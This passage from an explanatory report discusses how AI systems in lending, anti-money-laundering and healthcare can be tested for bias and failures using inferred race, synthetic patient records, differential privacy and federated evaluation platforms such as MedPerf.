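If the lender labelled every such applicant Black, it would mislabel a third of them. A lender that also offers mortgages can measure the method's error rate by testing it on mortgage applicants who reported their race. The rate may differ for credit card applicants, who are often younger and less likely to own a home.

These errors can hide bias. Suppose a model rejects 30% of Black applicants and 20% of White ones. If 80% of the applicants labelled Black are Black, and 10% of those labelled White are Black, the lender will see rejection rates of

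0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 28%

0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 20% = 21%

The measured gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, and the lender needs about twice as many applications to detect it. This assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to rejections. The method is best at identifying Black applicants who live in mostly Black areas, so if the model penalises those areas, the measured gap could instead be too large.

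Lenders also have a legal reason to avoid this kind of analysis. The results of a self-test are privileged if the lender corrects any likely violation, so agencies and applicants generally cannot use them to prove a violation of the Act. But the CFPB limits the privilege to tests that create new information, such as surveys of applicants. Statistical analysis of existing loan files does not qualify, and that presumably includes inferring race from the names and addresses in them. The results of the cheapest test can therefore become evidence in a lawsuit against the lender.

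A privileged self-test can also use fictitious applicants, matched so that they differ only in race. Like the Stanford clinicians' invented patients, they expose nobody's private data. But the lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily gives any part of the results to the public or a government agency, so it has a strong reason not to follow Stanford in publishing its failure cases.

### What changed in 2026

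The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* removed the "effects test" from Regulation B on April 22, 2026, and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than others without a legitimate business justification, even if nobody intended the harm. An example could be a model that isn't given applicants' race but rejects more Black applicants. The change took effect on July 21, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August.

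The CFPB's summary mentions no change to the ban on asking about race or to the self-test exception, but the new rule may narrow the exception indirectly. A self-test must be designed to check compliance with the Act or Regulation B. If these laws forbid only intentional discrimination, a test that looks for unintended gaps may no longer qualify, and the lender might then lose both the privilege and its permission to ask about race. The lender could argue that the test still qualifies because a gap is sometimes evidence of intent.

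State law still gives some lenders a reason to test. New Jersey has a disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The federal privilege does not apply to cases brought only under state law, so a New Jersey lender might have to hand over the results of a test it ran to comply with the state's rule.

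The federal change is also being challenged in court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers sued on October 29, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second lawsuit against the rule.

The CFPB also cut back a rule that requires lenders to report the race, ethnicity and sex of a small business's main owners when it applies for a loan. Lenders must comply by January 1, 2028. They will no longer have to report loan prices or reasons for denial, so outside researchers may be able to see that a lender rejected more Black owners but not the reasons it gave.

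### Hospitals as lenders, and medical debt

A hospital that lets a patient pay later is giving credit under Regulation B, even if it charges no interest. The CFPB's *§ 1002.3 Limited exceptions for certain classes of transactions* relaxes some duties when the agreement has no finance charge and allows no more than four instalments. The hospital may then ask about the patient's sex if it needs to for medical records, but the exception does not mention race.

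Suppose a hospital uses AI to decide which patients may defer a bill. Its billing office cannot ask about race when it considers a request, though the patient's medical record may already include it. The hospital could probably use that record to check the AI for bias as part of its health care operations. But Regulation B does not require the hospital to keep records of these requests, so it may have no record of the refusals it would need to check. An AI that decides who gets free or discounted care probably falls outside Regulation B, because the hospital is forgiving a debt rather than deferring it.

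Ordinary lenders also see medical debts. In one of the CFPB's examples, a man applying for a $10,000 home equity loan lists a $50,000 debt to a facility that treats a potentially terminal disease. The lender may check whether he is keeping up with the payments, as it would for any other debt, but it must not count the illness against him. A language model reading his application could infer the illness from the facility's name. A tester can check for this by resubmitting the application with the same debt owed to a furniture shop.

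### Suspicious activity reports

When a bank's software flags an unusual transaction, an investigator reviews the alert. If the bank suspects a crime such as money laundering, it files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The investigator's decision is human feedback on the detection model, and a decision to file is confidential by law.

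A bank must keep a suspicious activity report secret even from the customer, because disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file. This secrecy does not cover the underlying transactions and documents, according to FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators. A bank may discuss dates, amounts and names with another bank, even if someone there could guess that a report exists.

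Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts and has filed reports on 500 of them. This rule would not stop it from sending another bank the transactions behind all 10,000, but it could not mark the 500. The second bank could run its own model on the transactions but would not know which ones the first bank's investigators had found suspicious.

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects banks from liability when they share such information, if they register with FinCEN. In June 2026 FinCEN clarified that a suspicion of fraud is enough, without evidence that anyone laundered the proceeds. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* (2026) explains that banks may exchange alerts from their monitoring systems, including any personal details, and build what they learn into those systems. OCC's *FinCEN Guidance on Voluntary Information Sharing*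 (2026), from the regulator of national banks, lists examples such as a new payee followed by a large transfer. Two banks may also discuss a case when considering a joint report.

A bank can share such information with another bank even if it has no reason to think the information concerns that bank's customers. HIPAA is much stricter, since a hospital generally may not send an identifiable failure case to another hospital that never treated the patient. Pooling helps in both fields because a single institution may have no examples of a rare failure. If a model misses a type of scam that affects one account in 100,000, a bank with 50,000 accounts has about a 39% chance of having any examples, while 20 such banks should have about ten between them.

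Banks may use what they receive under section 314(b) only to fight money laundering and the underlying fraud, according to American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, so they could not reuse it to improve a customer service chatbot. Software vendors usually cannot join on their own because the scheme is for financial institutions and their associations. Most health insurers cannot join either, because they generally lack the anti-money-laundering duties that would make them eligible. If a clinic bills for treatment it never gave, its bank may see the money move to a new account while the insurer sees the false claims, but section 314(b) does not cover sharing between the two.

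Even full access to the reports would not show everything a model misses. A report records a bank's suspicion, which may be wrong, and the bank files no report when neither its software nor its staff notice a crime. Banks could also train a shared detector by federated methods, exchanging model updates instead of customers' records. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026), from the software company Sherpa.ai, tests such training for finance and medicine, but with public datasets.

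### The UK regulator's testing schemes

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) helps firms test AI before they rely on it widely. Its Digital Sandbox supplies synthetic data to firms that are still experimenting. Synthetic transactions suit money-laundering detection because their makers can label every criminal without revealing a real suspicious activity report. But the simulated criminals use only methods the makers thought of, and the clinicians' invented cases have the same weakness.

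The FCA also runs a Supercharged Sandbox for early experiments and AI Live Testing for firms ready to use AI with real customers. In AI Live Testing, FCA staff and Advai, a company that tests AI systems, help each firm check its risk controls and plan how to monitor the system in use. Towers (2026), who heads an FCA data science unit, describes the scheme as testing in "real-world conditions" with regulatory support and oversight.

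| Group | Testing began | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | October 2025 | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl |
| Second | April 2026 | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (Scottish Widows), Palindrome, UBS |

*FCA selects more firms for AI live testing* (Financial Planning Today) names the first group of firms in the FCA's live AI testing, and *FCA selects firms for second cohort to live test AI applications* (Investment International) names the second. Jones (2026), in *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing*, reports that the uses include detecting money laundering, checking identity and explaining credit scores to consumers.

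The FCA has not yet published an evaluation, but it has promised a report in the first quarter of 2027 (FCA, *AI Live Testing*, 2025). The second group should finish by the end of 2026 (The Paypers, *FCA selects second cohort for AI Live Testing programme*, 2026). The FCA (2026) also planned to publish examples of good and poor practice before the end of 2026. It reported a 49% rise in applications to two of its other innovation programmes, which shows that firms want this kind of help but does not show that supervised testing finds errors they would otherwise miss.

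A bank that joins the scheme must still comply with the UK's version of the GDPR, which another regulator enforces, so it needs a lawful basis for using customers' data. Other firms will probably learn about the bank's failures mainly from what the FCA publishes.

### How the obstacles differ from those in health

| | Patient's record | Loan applicant's race | Suspicious activity report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
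| Who holds the information | Hospital, insurer and their contractors | The applicant, and usually the lender if the loan is a mortgage | The bank and FinCEN |
| Who generally may not have it | People outside the patient's care and the hospital's operations | The lender, for most other loans | The customer and most other people |
| Whether the person can consent to its use in testing | Yes | Yes, if the lender runs a self-test | No |
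| What testers can use instead | De-identified or invented cases | Inferred race or fictitious applicants | Underlying transactions or synthetic data |

Asking more people for permission would bring in more medical cases, but it cannot help with suspicious activity reports, because a customer cannot agree to share a report that the bank is not allowed to tell him about.

Lenders can often learn whether they were right to approve a loan, because they see whether the borrower repays. But if a model wrongly rejects someone, the lender never finds out that the person would have repaid, even if the law lets it keep and study the whole application.

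Financial firms in the UK can also test a system under their regulator's supervision. The HHS office that enforces HIPAA offers no such scheme, so a US hospital that wants to test an AI on its patients' records has to decide with its lawyers which permission applies.

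## Synthetic patient records

A hospital that is not allowed to send its vendor real failure cases can sometimes send synthetic data, which are artificial records that resemble real ones. Clinicians in red-team exercises invent patients one at a time, but software can produce whole populations with years of prescriptions, test results and notes. Whether privacy law applies depends mainly on whether the software used real patients' records.

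### Three ways to make a patient

Synthea is a free program that generates patient records from rules. According to NIH's *Synthea Synthetic Data Overview*, it takes the make-up of a region's population from the US census, creates people at random to match, and simulates each one from birth until death or the present day. The simulation uses disease modules, which model how a disease develops and how doctors treat it. A module for an irregular heartbeat might give a certain share of 70-year-olds the condition each year and put most of them on a blood thinner. The modules' makers take such figures from public statistics and care guidelines, never from an individual's record. HIPAA and the GDPR therefore do not restrict the process, and the eCQI Resource Center's *Synthea*, a US government page, describes the output as free of privacy restrictions.

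Synthea produces coded entries but no typed notes, so a test built on it alone could not include the cardiologist's instruction to restart warfarin. *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints* (2026) describes a test set for which staff acted as clinicians for Synthea patients, entering orders and nursing forms into a record system. These synthetic patients may still resemble one another too closely and have simpler patterns of missing data than real patients do.

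Neural generators learn from real patient records. Many recent ones work like Foresight, predicting a patient's next medical event from earlier events. To create a synthetic record, the generator picks a likely first event, then a likely next one, and so on.

Developers can also ask a language model to write the notes. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026), from NHS England's data science team, offers 70 invented patients with 20 to 50 notes each. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) surveys an approach in which the clinical facts come from a source other than the model, which only puts them into words. The model receives no patient data if people invent those facts, but hospital staff who paste in a real note and ask for a disguised version are using PHI.

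| Method | What goes in | Does privacy law cover the making? | Does it cover the finished records? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules and disease models | Public statistics and guidelines | No | No |
| Generator trained on real records | Real patients' records | Yes | Yes, unless the output counts as de-identified or anonymous |
| Language model given invented facts | An outline or teaching material | No | No |
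| Language model given real notes | Real patients' notes | Yes | Yes, unless the output counts as de-identified or anonymous |

A US hospital has a good argument that it may train a generator on patient records without asking patients, because HIPAA lets it use protected health information to create de-identified data. An EU hospital needs a lawful basis and an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, as it would for any other use of the records.

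The legal status of the output is less certain. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026) point out in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* that neither HIPAA nor the GDPR prescribes a technical test for it, and *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research* calls it legally ambiguous under both. New guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), may help, but it is still a draft. Under the draft, information is anonymous if it does not relate to a person or if the person is not identifiable, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Synthea's patients meet the first condition, but if a trained generator produced a patient who matched the ferry passenger in everything but name, that record might meet neither.

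### Membership inference and differential privacy

Researchers test a synthetic dataset's privacy by attacking it. *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care* describes several kinds of attack. In attribute inference, someone who knows part of a patient's record uses the synthetic data to guess the rest, such as an HIV diagnosis. In membership inference, someone who has a patient's details tries to determine whether that patient was in the generator's training data. Membership alone can be harmful. If the generator was trained on an addiction clinic's records, for example, membership reveals that the patient went there.

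A simple attacker measures how closely the synthetic records resemble the target's record and guesses that the target is a member if the resemblance exceeds a threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members the attacker correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members wrongly identified as members. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

Differential privacy limits what any such attacker can achieve. During training, the developer caps how much each record can change the generator and adds random noise. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible outputs,

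P(output in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S, without the record) + δ

The number ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller one means stronger protection. δ is a small allowance for failure. Let *S* be all the outputs that would make the attacker guess "member". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate and the one on the right is the false-positive rate, so

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

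If an attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, they can identify at most e^ε × 1% of members, plus δ. Leaving δ aside, that limit is about 2.7% at ε = 1 and 55% at ε = 4. At ε = 8 it is 2,981%, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds 100%. A developer who advertises "differential privacy" without stating ε therefore promises very little.

The limit also applies to one record at a time. If a patient contributes 17 visits and the developer counts each as a separate record, a budget of 1 per record can become 17 for the patient.

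### How much synthetic records leak

Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, attacked synthetic versions of four text collections, including one of 604 hospital discharge summaries. They used a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, to produce 100 synthetic datasets for each setting, about half of which had the target record in their source data. They then tried 32 similarity measures and reported the one that worked best.

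The table gives the results for discharge summaries of patients with at least eight of the conditions the dataset tracks. The generator had trained on these summaries, and the attacker could also run the generator. Random guessing would find 5% of members.

| Privacy budget | Members found at a false-positive rate of up to 5% | Most that the bound allows, ignoring δ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No differential privacy | 28% | No limit |
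| ε = 4 | 8% | No limit |
| ε = 1 | 3% | 13.6% |

Differential privacy removed most of the leakage, even at ε = 4, where the bound guarantees no protection. The small amount that remained is harder to interpret. On financial news, the best attack found 16% of members at ε = 0.5, although the bound at that budget is about 8%. If the team implemented differential privacy correctly, part of the 16% must be luck, which is likely when researchers test 32 measures on roughly 50 members and pick the best after seeing the results.

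About a tenth of the records accounted for some 40% of the leakage that remained under differential privacy. These records differed from one synthetic dataset to the next, and no feature of a record predicted whether it would be among them. A hospital therefore cannot solve the problem by leaving out its most unusual patients beforehand.

Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues (2026), in *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*, got a more reassuring result without differential privacy. They trained four generators on intensive care measurements from MIMIC, such as heart rate and blood pressure. Once a generator had more than 500 training samples, no attack did better than chance. But some of the attacks were weak. As a check, the researchers gave them the real training data in place of synthetic data, and two still failed on time series with more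 than 250 samples.

Their scores are also averages, which can hide a few badly exposed patients. Suppose an attack always succeeds on 10 patients and is no better than a coin toss on the other 9,990. Its average success is

(10 × 100% + 9,990 × 50%) / 10,000 = 50.05%

which looks like guessing. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, found this pattern in models that diagnose patients. They trained 200 models on each of seven medical datasets and measured the risk to each patient separately. Some patients were almost perfectly identifiable while the average stayed near chance. In emergency department records, patients with Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes, appeared among the most exposed 1% of records more than twice as often as in the whole dataset. Nobody has shown that synthetic record generators expose the same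 groups, but a developer who reports only an average would not find out.

Stibbe and colleagues propose a test of whether a generator has memorised individual patients' records. The developer adds a random label, A or B, to the end of each training record and later checks whether the generator predicts the right one. Nothing in a patient's illness could reveal the label, so a generator that consistently gets it right must have memorised it. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty about the right label, a generator scored 0.97 for its 1,000 training patients and about 0 for patients it had not seen. The researchers had deliberately overtrained it, so the result shows that the test can detect memorisation but does not show how much ordinary generators memorise.

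Many developers of synthetic patient records test privacy with less useful measures or don't test it at all. *Methods for Generating and Evaluating Synthetic Longitudinal Patient Data*, a review of generators for long patient histories, found that 19 studies (53%) addressed privacy. In other work, the most common measures check how similar synthetic records are to real ones. *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* advises against these measures because nobody can say precisely what a given similarity means for privacy. It recommends testing for membership and attribute inference, even under differential privacy, unless ε is close to zero.

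### Test scores on synthetic and real reports

A synthetic test can be fully private and still produce wrong results about a model. Hart and Bergamaschi (2026), in *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, compared how well seven language models found details such as tumour type and the distance to the edge of the removed tissue in synthetic and real breast cancer reports. The synthetic test had 864 short cases, 445 of which contained details to find. The real test had 6,651 details that experts had marked in 90 de-identified reports.

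| Model | Details missed in synthetic cases | Details missed in real reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 3.6% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 14B | 4.9% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 8.0% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.8% | 38.2% |

The models finished in the same order on both tests, which would happen by chance once in 5,040 times. But every model missed about four to six times as many details in the real reports. A hospital could have used the synthetic test to choose the best model, but it would have badly underestimated how many details its staff would need to add by hand. (The paper's own figure for the gap, 11 to 32 percentage points, compares two different measures. The like-for-like fall is 10 to 28 points.)

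More realistic synthetic cases would probably have narrowed the gap. One of Hart and Bergamaschi's cases read "Tumor Site (Note B): At least:. nan. Found number 8" ("nan" is what software prints for a missing value). Pathologists don't write like that, and real reports are much longer.

Systems do not always rank the same on synthetic data as on real data. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) tested systems that look up documents before answering, on subjects outside medicine. Synthetic and human-written questions produced mostly similar rankings when the researchers varied how much text a system retrieved, but the rankings often disagreed when they compared different language models. One possible reason is that the style of the synthetic questions, which GPT-4o wrote, favoured GPT-4o.

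### Synthetic charts and simulated patients

In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) created the clinical facts and the notes in separate steps. They took 5,602 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, extracted the diagnoses and findings, and combined compatible questions into 1,268 patients with several hospital visits each. A language model, Kimi 2.5, then wrote the connecting history. The team knows the right answers because they fixed each patient's diagnoses before Kimi wrote anything. With a real chart, a tester often cannot tell whether the model being tested made a mistake or a doctor left something out.

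Synthetic records can also replace some human feedback. Park and colleagues released 800 of their synthetic patients for training, with 7,619 tasks that software can score automatically. A developer could use them to train a model to find diagnoses in a long record without a clinician correcting each attempt. The quality of this feedback depends on the scoring rules. The best of ten models scored 0.55 out of 1 for summarising a chart, while physicians who tried a small subset averaged 0.05. Doctors write short summaries, but the score rewards listing every key finding, so a model trained on it might learn to write longer summaries than doctors want.

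A version of Kimi 2.5, the model that helped build the test, scored highest on diagnosis. It led GPT 5.3 by only 0.03, so familiarity with its own wording could explain the lead.

To check realism, ten physicians each reviewed five synthetic charts and five real ones from MIMIC. The researchers had first put the real charts into the same layout as the synthetic ones and removed sections that only one kind of chart contained. The physicians correctly identified charts as real or synthetic 53% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The result shows that five of the synthetic patients looked plausible, but the team acknowledges that its charts do not deliberately include missing information, contradictions or documentation errors.

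Language models can also play the patient in tests of health chatbots. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* compared such simulations with real people. Participants read a medical scenario, consulted a language model, then named a relevant condition and chose what kind of care to seek. The researchers repeated the experiment with a language model in the participant's role, for 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, better on average than the people did. Their results were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 percentage points higher on choosing care, people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher, with wide margins of error.

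A developer who used only the simulations would have overestimated how well people manage with the chatbot's help. Checking the simulator's facts would not necessarily reveal this, because a simulated patient can get its medical details right and still explain symptoms more clearly than a frightened person would. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI*, a nurse and a psychology graduate did this kind of check, marking whether simulated patients stated their medical details correctly. They counted "happy pills" as correct for Prozac.

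### Whether rare failures survive

The main objection to using synthetic data in red-teaming is that generators reproduce common patterns better than the rare cases testers are looking for. *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort* reports that a generator reproduced common metabolic conditions well, but was less accurate for psychiatric and neurological conditions in men and rare cancers in women. *A case study comparing anonymized and synthetic health insurance claims data*, which examined medication safety, warns that results that depend on rare events may not be reproducible from protected data.

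Better generators can reduce this problem, but strong privacy protection makes part of it unavoidable. Suppose three of a hospital's 6,000 discharge records have a blood thinner on hold with a restart date only in a typed note. Without those three records, the generator would have a 0.1% chance of producing any patient with this pattern. Differential privacy limits how much the three together can raise that chance. At ε = 1, ignoring δ, the limit is

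e^(3 × 1) × 0.1% ≈ 2%

The synthetic dataset will therefore almost certainly lack the pattern. A larger ε could preserve it, but would weaken the protection of those three patients.

Generating more synthetic records does not help measure how often a rare failure happens. A hospital could turn 6,000 real records into 600,000 synthetic ones and find no dangerous errors, but it could not use the rule of three to conclude that the rate of such errors was below 1 in 200,000. The extra records contain no information about patients who were not in the real records.

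If synthetic records lack rare cases, testers can add them deliberately. *SYNRARE* (Truong and Röttger, 2026) extends Synthea so that users can add patients with a rare disease and control how much those patients differ from the others. A language model can add rare cases to synthetic notes, but someone has to ask for them. In *Quality Assessment of Large Language Model–Generated Medical Dialogue for Clinical Vignettes*, GPT-4o wrote 47 doctor-patient conversations. It included the diagnosis in 45 of them, as instructed, and the course of treatment in none.

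For the warfarin failure, a developer could have a language model write 500 records in which a drug is on hold, varying the drug, the restart date and the wording. Suppose the hospital's AI omits the drug from 40% of the summaries. The hospital then searches its own records, which HIPAA permits as health care operations, and finds that 1 discharge in 800 has this pattern. The estimated overall failure rate is

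40% × 1/800 = 1 in 2,000

The developer needs only the count from the hospital and no patient records. The true rate could be higher if the AI makes more mistakes on real notes, as the models did on real cancer reports.

Like the clinicians' invented cases, records written on purpose are very good for studying a known failure but poor at revealing an unknown one.

### Which tests suit synthetic records

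| Testing task | Suitability | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking that software can read and write records | Good | Synthea exports patients in standard record formats |
| Rerunning a known failure on every new version | Good | If the case contains no patient data, HIPAA does not require anyone to delete it |
| Changing one detail to find its effect | Good | The tester controls everything else in the record |
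| Choosing a shortlist of models | Fair | The ranking carried over for cancer reports but not for general questions |
| Estimating how often a model will fail in a hospital | Poor | Models missed far more in real reports |
| Finding failures nobody has thought of | Poor | Generators favour common patterns, and authors write what they expect |

Hospitals can use synthetic records to report AI failures they have already found to a vendor. Staff could write a synthetic version of the ferry passenger's record, changing the accident, age and dates, and run the AI on both. If the AI omits the warfarin from both summaries, the synthetic record has kept the cause of the error. If the AI includes it in the synthetic record's summary, staff can restore the original details one at a time until the omission returns, which helps show what caused it. Because the synthetic record is based on a real one,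 the hospital still has to make sure it meets HIPAA's de-identification standard before the vendor adds it to a permanent test.

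## Federated evaluation: MedPerf

Federated evaluation also lets a developer test a model on real hospital records without the hospital sharing them. The hospital receives a copy of the finished model, runs it on its own patients' records and returns only the results. Stanford does much the same with MedHELM's private datasets, but at a single institution. MedPerf, a free platform from the engineering consortium MLCommons, lets many hospitals run the same test.

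### Testing a model and training one

In federated evaluation, the model does not change, and each hospital sends only scores. Federated training, usually called federated learning, puts patients' privacy at more risk. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the updated parameters to a central server. The server averages them, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more patients, and sends the combined model back for another round.

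Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained language models with 8 billion parameters to find problems, drugs and tests in clinical notes. The sites exchanged only a small set of added parameters, which cut the traffic by 98.5%. Each site still exchanged roughly 120 million numbers per round, some of which could reflect an individual patient's record. A test result, by contrast, may consist of two numbers, the cases tested and the cases the model got right. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, report that the hospital's computer needs no network connection during a test, which makes it easier to establish exactly what the test produced.

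Federated training can give a small hospital a better model than it could build alone. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) found that it helped most at hospitals with few records, and that a hospital's own model became competitive at about 3,000 training examples. The study covered 122,251 intensive care stays in three US health systems, according to MedTech Spectrum's *Federated AI models enable hospitals to train across decentralised patient records*. A model still needs testing at each hospital, regardless of how it was trained. Li and colleagues cite a language model for predicting hospital admissions whose accuracy fell by more than 20% on patients from elsewhere.

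### How a MedPerf test works

MedPerf's first users tested models on scans and surgical videos, but Karargyris and colleagues intend the same steps to work for text. Ten hospitals might, for example, use MedPerf to measure how often an AI system omits paused drugs from discharge summaries.

1. A benchmark committee, which may include clinicians, regulators and patients' representatives, defines the test. It decides which discharges count, how clinicians should mark the correct answers and how to calculate the score. It also supplies a program that prepares the data, an example model and a program that calculates scores. Each comes in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run, so that it works on different hospitals' computers.
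2. The developer puts its model in a container and registers it. After a trial run to check that the model is compatible with the test, the committee approves it.
3. Each hospital extracts its records, and its clinicians mark the paused drugs. The preparation program converts the records to a common format and looks for corrupted data. The hospital registers the dataset without uploading it, though it may agree to share summary statistics.
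4. The hospital downloads the model, reviews it for safety and runs it. The scoring program compares the model's output with the clinicians' answers and writes the scores to a file.
5. The hospital reads the file and decides whether to send it.
6. The MedPerf server combines the approved scores, and the committee releases them under rules it set beforehand.

The ferry passenger's record would stay at his hospital, which might report to the server only that the system omitted paused drugs from 3 of the hospital's 6,000 summaries. But the hospital would still be using his PHI, so the test would have to qualify as health care operations, or as research with his authorization or a waiver. Federated evaluation avoids disclosing PHI to the developer, which is usually harder to justify than the hospital's own use.

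### The pilot studies and the brain tumour challenge

Karargyris and colleagues report four pilot studies. Three tested models for outlining brain tumours, outlining the pancreas and recognising the stages of an operation on video, and the fourth tested MedPerf in the cloud. Only the surgical pilot used private data. The others showed that the software worked, but not that hospitals would agree to run it, because their datasets were public. Users complained about thin documentation and error messages with too little detail.

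The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, a competition for models that outline brain tumours on scans, was a much harder test. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of its 2022 round. The organisers sent 41 models to 32 institutions on six continents, which held test scans of 2,625 patients. Five models were new entries and 36 came from an earlier competition.

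They scored each outline by its overlap with one that experts had approved:

Dice score = 2 × overlap / (size of the experts' outline + size of the model's outline)

If the experts mark 100 small cubes of the scan as tumour and the model marks 90, with 80 in common, the score is 160/190, or 0.84. Two experts who outline the same tumour typically score about 0.83 against each other.

The best model's median score was above 0.9 at most institutions. It did noticeably worse at several others, and it failed on individual patients even where it usually did well. The top models scored similarly at any one institution, but scores varied far more between institutions. A hospital choosing among them would have learned more from its own patients' scans than from the overall ranking.

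Getting the software to run everywhere took several weeks of emails and video calls, and five institutions managed to run only some of the models. Running all 41 models on 100 patients was quicker, taking 86 hours on one graphics processor, or about 75 seconds per patient for each model.

The organisers also had trouble checking the reference labels. After the challenge, 16 institutions shared the scans of 1,201 patients. One of the organisers reviewed them and found major labelling errors in 125 cases (10.4%), including empty outlines and duplicate scans. The organisers could not inspect the other scans, which made up more than half of the test. Hospitals can do part of this check themselves by first reviewing the cases where a good model scores worst. In this challenge, the lowest-scoring fifth of cases contained 54% of the major errors.

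Radiologists at many of the hospitals had also made their reference outlines by correcting ones drawn by older models. One of those models was nnU-Net, and the winning entry was built on nnU-Net too, so scoring against these outlines may have favoured it.

### MedPerf since 2023

MedPerf now has a browser interface, so hospital staff no longer have to type commands. MLCommons reports that seven sites in North America and Europe used it to test a model that outlines brain tumours after surgery, on 1,568 scans. The model was trained by federated learning on 10,208 scans at 53 sites. Evan Calabrese, who leads the study, said the seven sites worked without significant support delays, which would be a clear improvement on 2022.

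In August 2026, MLCommons and Google made MedPerf available in a sealed part of Google's cloud. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, explains that the hardware isolates the test and encrypts the computer's memory, so neither the participants nor Google can see the patient data or the model's code during the test. This gives companies less reason to fear that a hospital will copy their models. But in this version the records go to Google's computers, so a US hospital would presumably need a business associate agreement with Google. MLCommons has also built a prototype that automatically enforces the data owner's terms inside a sealed environment that the hospital can keep on its own premises.

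Mitchell also reports that one model was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% at another. If the first institution supplied 900 cases and the second 100, the combined accuracy would be 91.8%, and a reader would not notice the low accuracy at the second. Committees should therefore publish results by site, unless a site is so small that its scores could identify patients.

In a less favourable outside assessment, *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (Süwer, Klemm and colleagues, 2026) rated 14 existing platforms for federated work against five requirements, and MedPerf met the fewest.

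| Requirement | Rating of MedPerf |
| --- | --- |
| Converts different hospitals' data to a shared format and checks its quality | Partly met |
| Secures access, lets the hospital control disclosure and logs every use of patient data | Not met |
| Keeps versions of each procedure so that others can reuse them | Not met |
| Shows how many suitable patients each hospital has before a project starts | Not met |
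| Records approvals, versions and participants | Not met |

These ratings deserve somewhat less weight because Süwer and colleagues drew up the requirements for federated training, and the only platform that met all five was their own, FL-Net. FL-Net has so far run only on public data on a shared server, though ten hospitals in nine countries are due to test it. The last rating also looks harsh, because Karargyris and colleagues describe a server that records who ran each step and the results. Still, a hospital that joins a MedPerf test should probably keep its own log of who used which records. A committee will also have to ask each hospital how many suitable patients it has.

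### Why language models are harder to test this way

Federated tests of language models are still rare, but *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* comes close to one. The researchers used a language model at several US hospitals to identify care home residents from doctors' admission notes. They needed identifiable notes because a note may mention a care home only by name, which de-identification would remove. The institutions had approved only one model for use with such notes and ran different versions of it, so presumably each processed its own patients' notes. If the model does better at one hospital, the cause could be the patients, the notes or the version, although the researchers thought the version unlikely to matter much.

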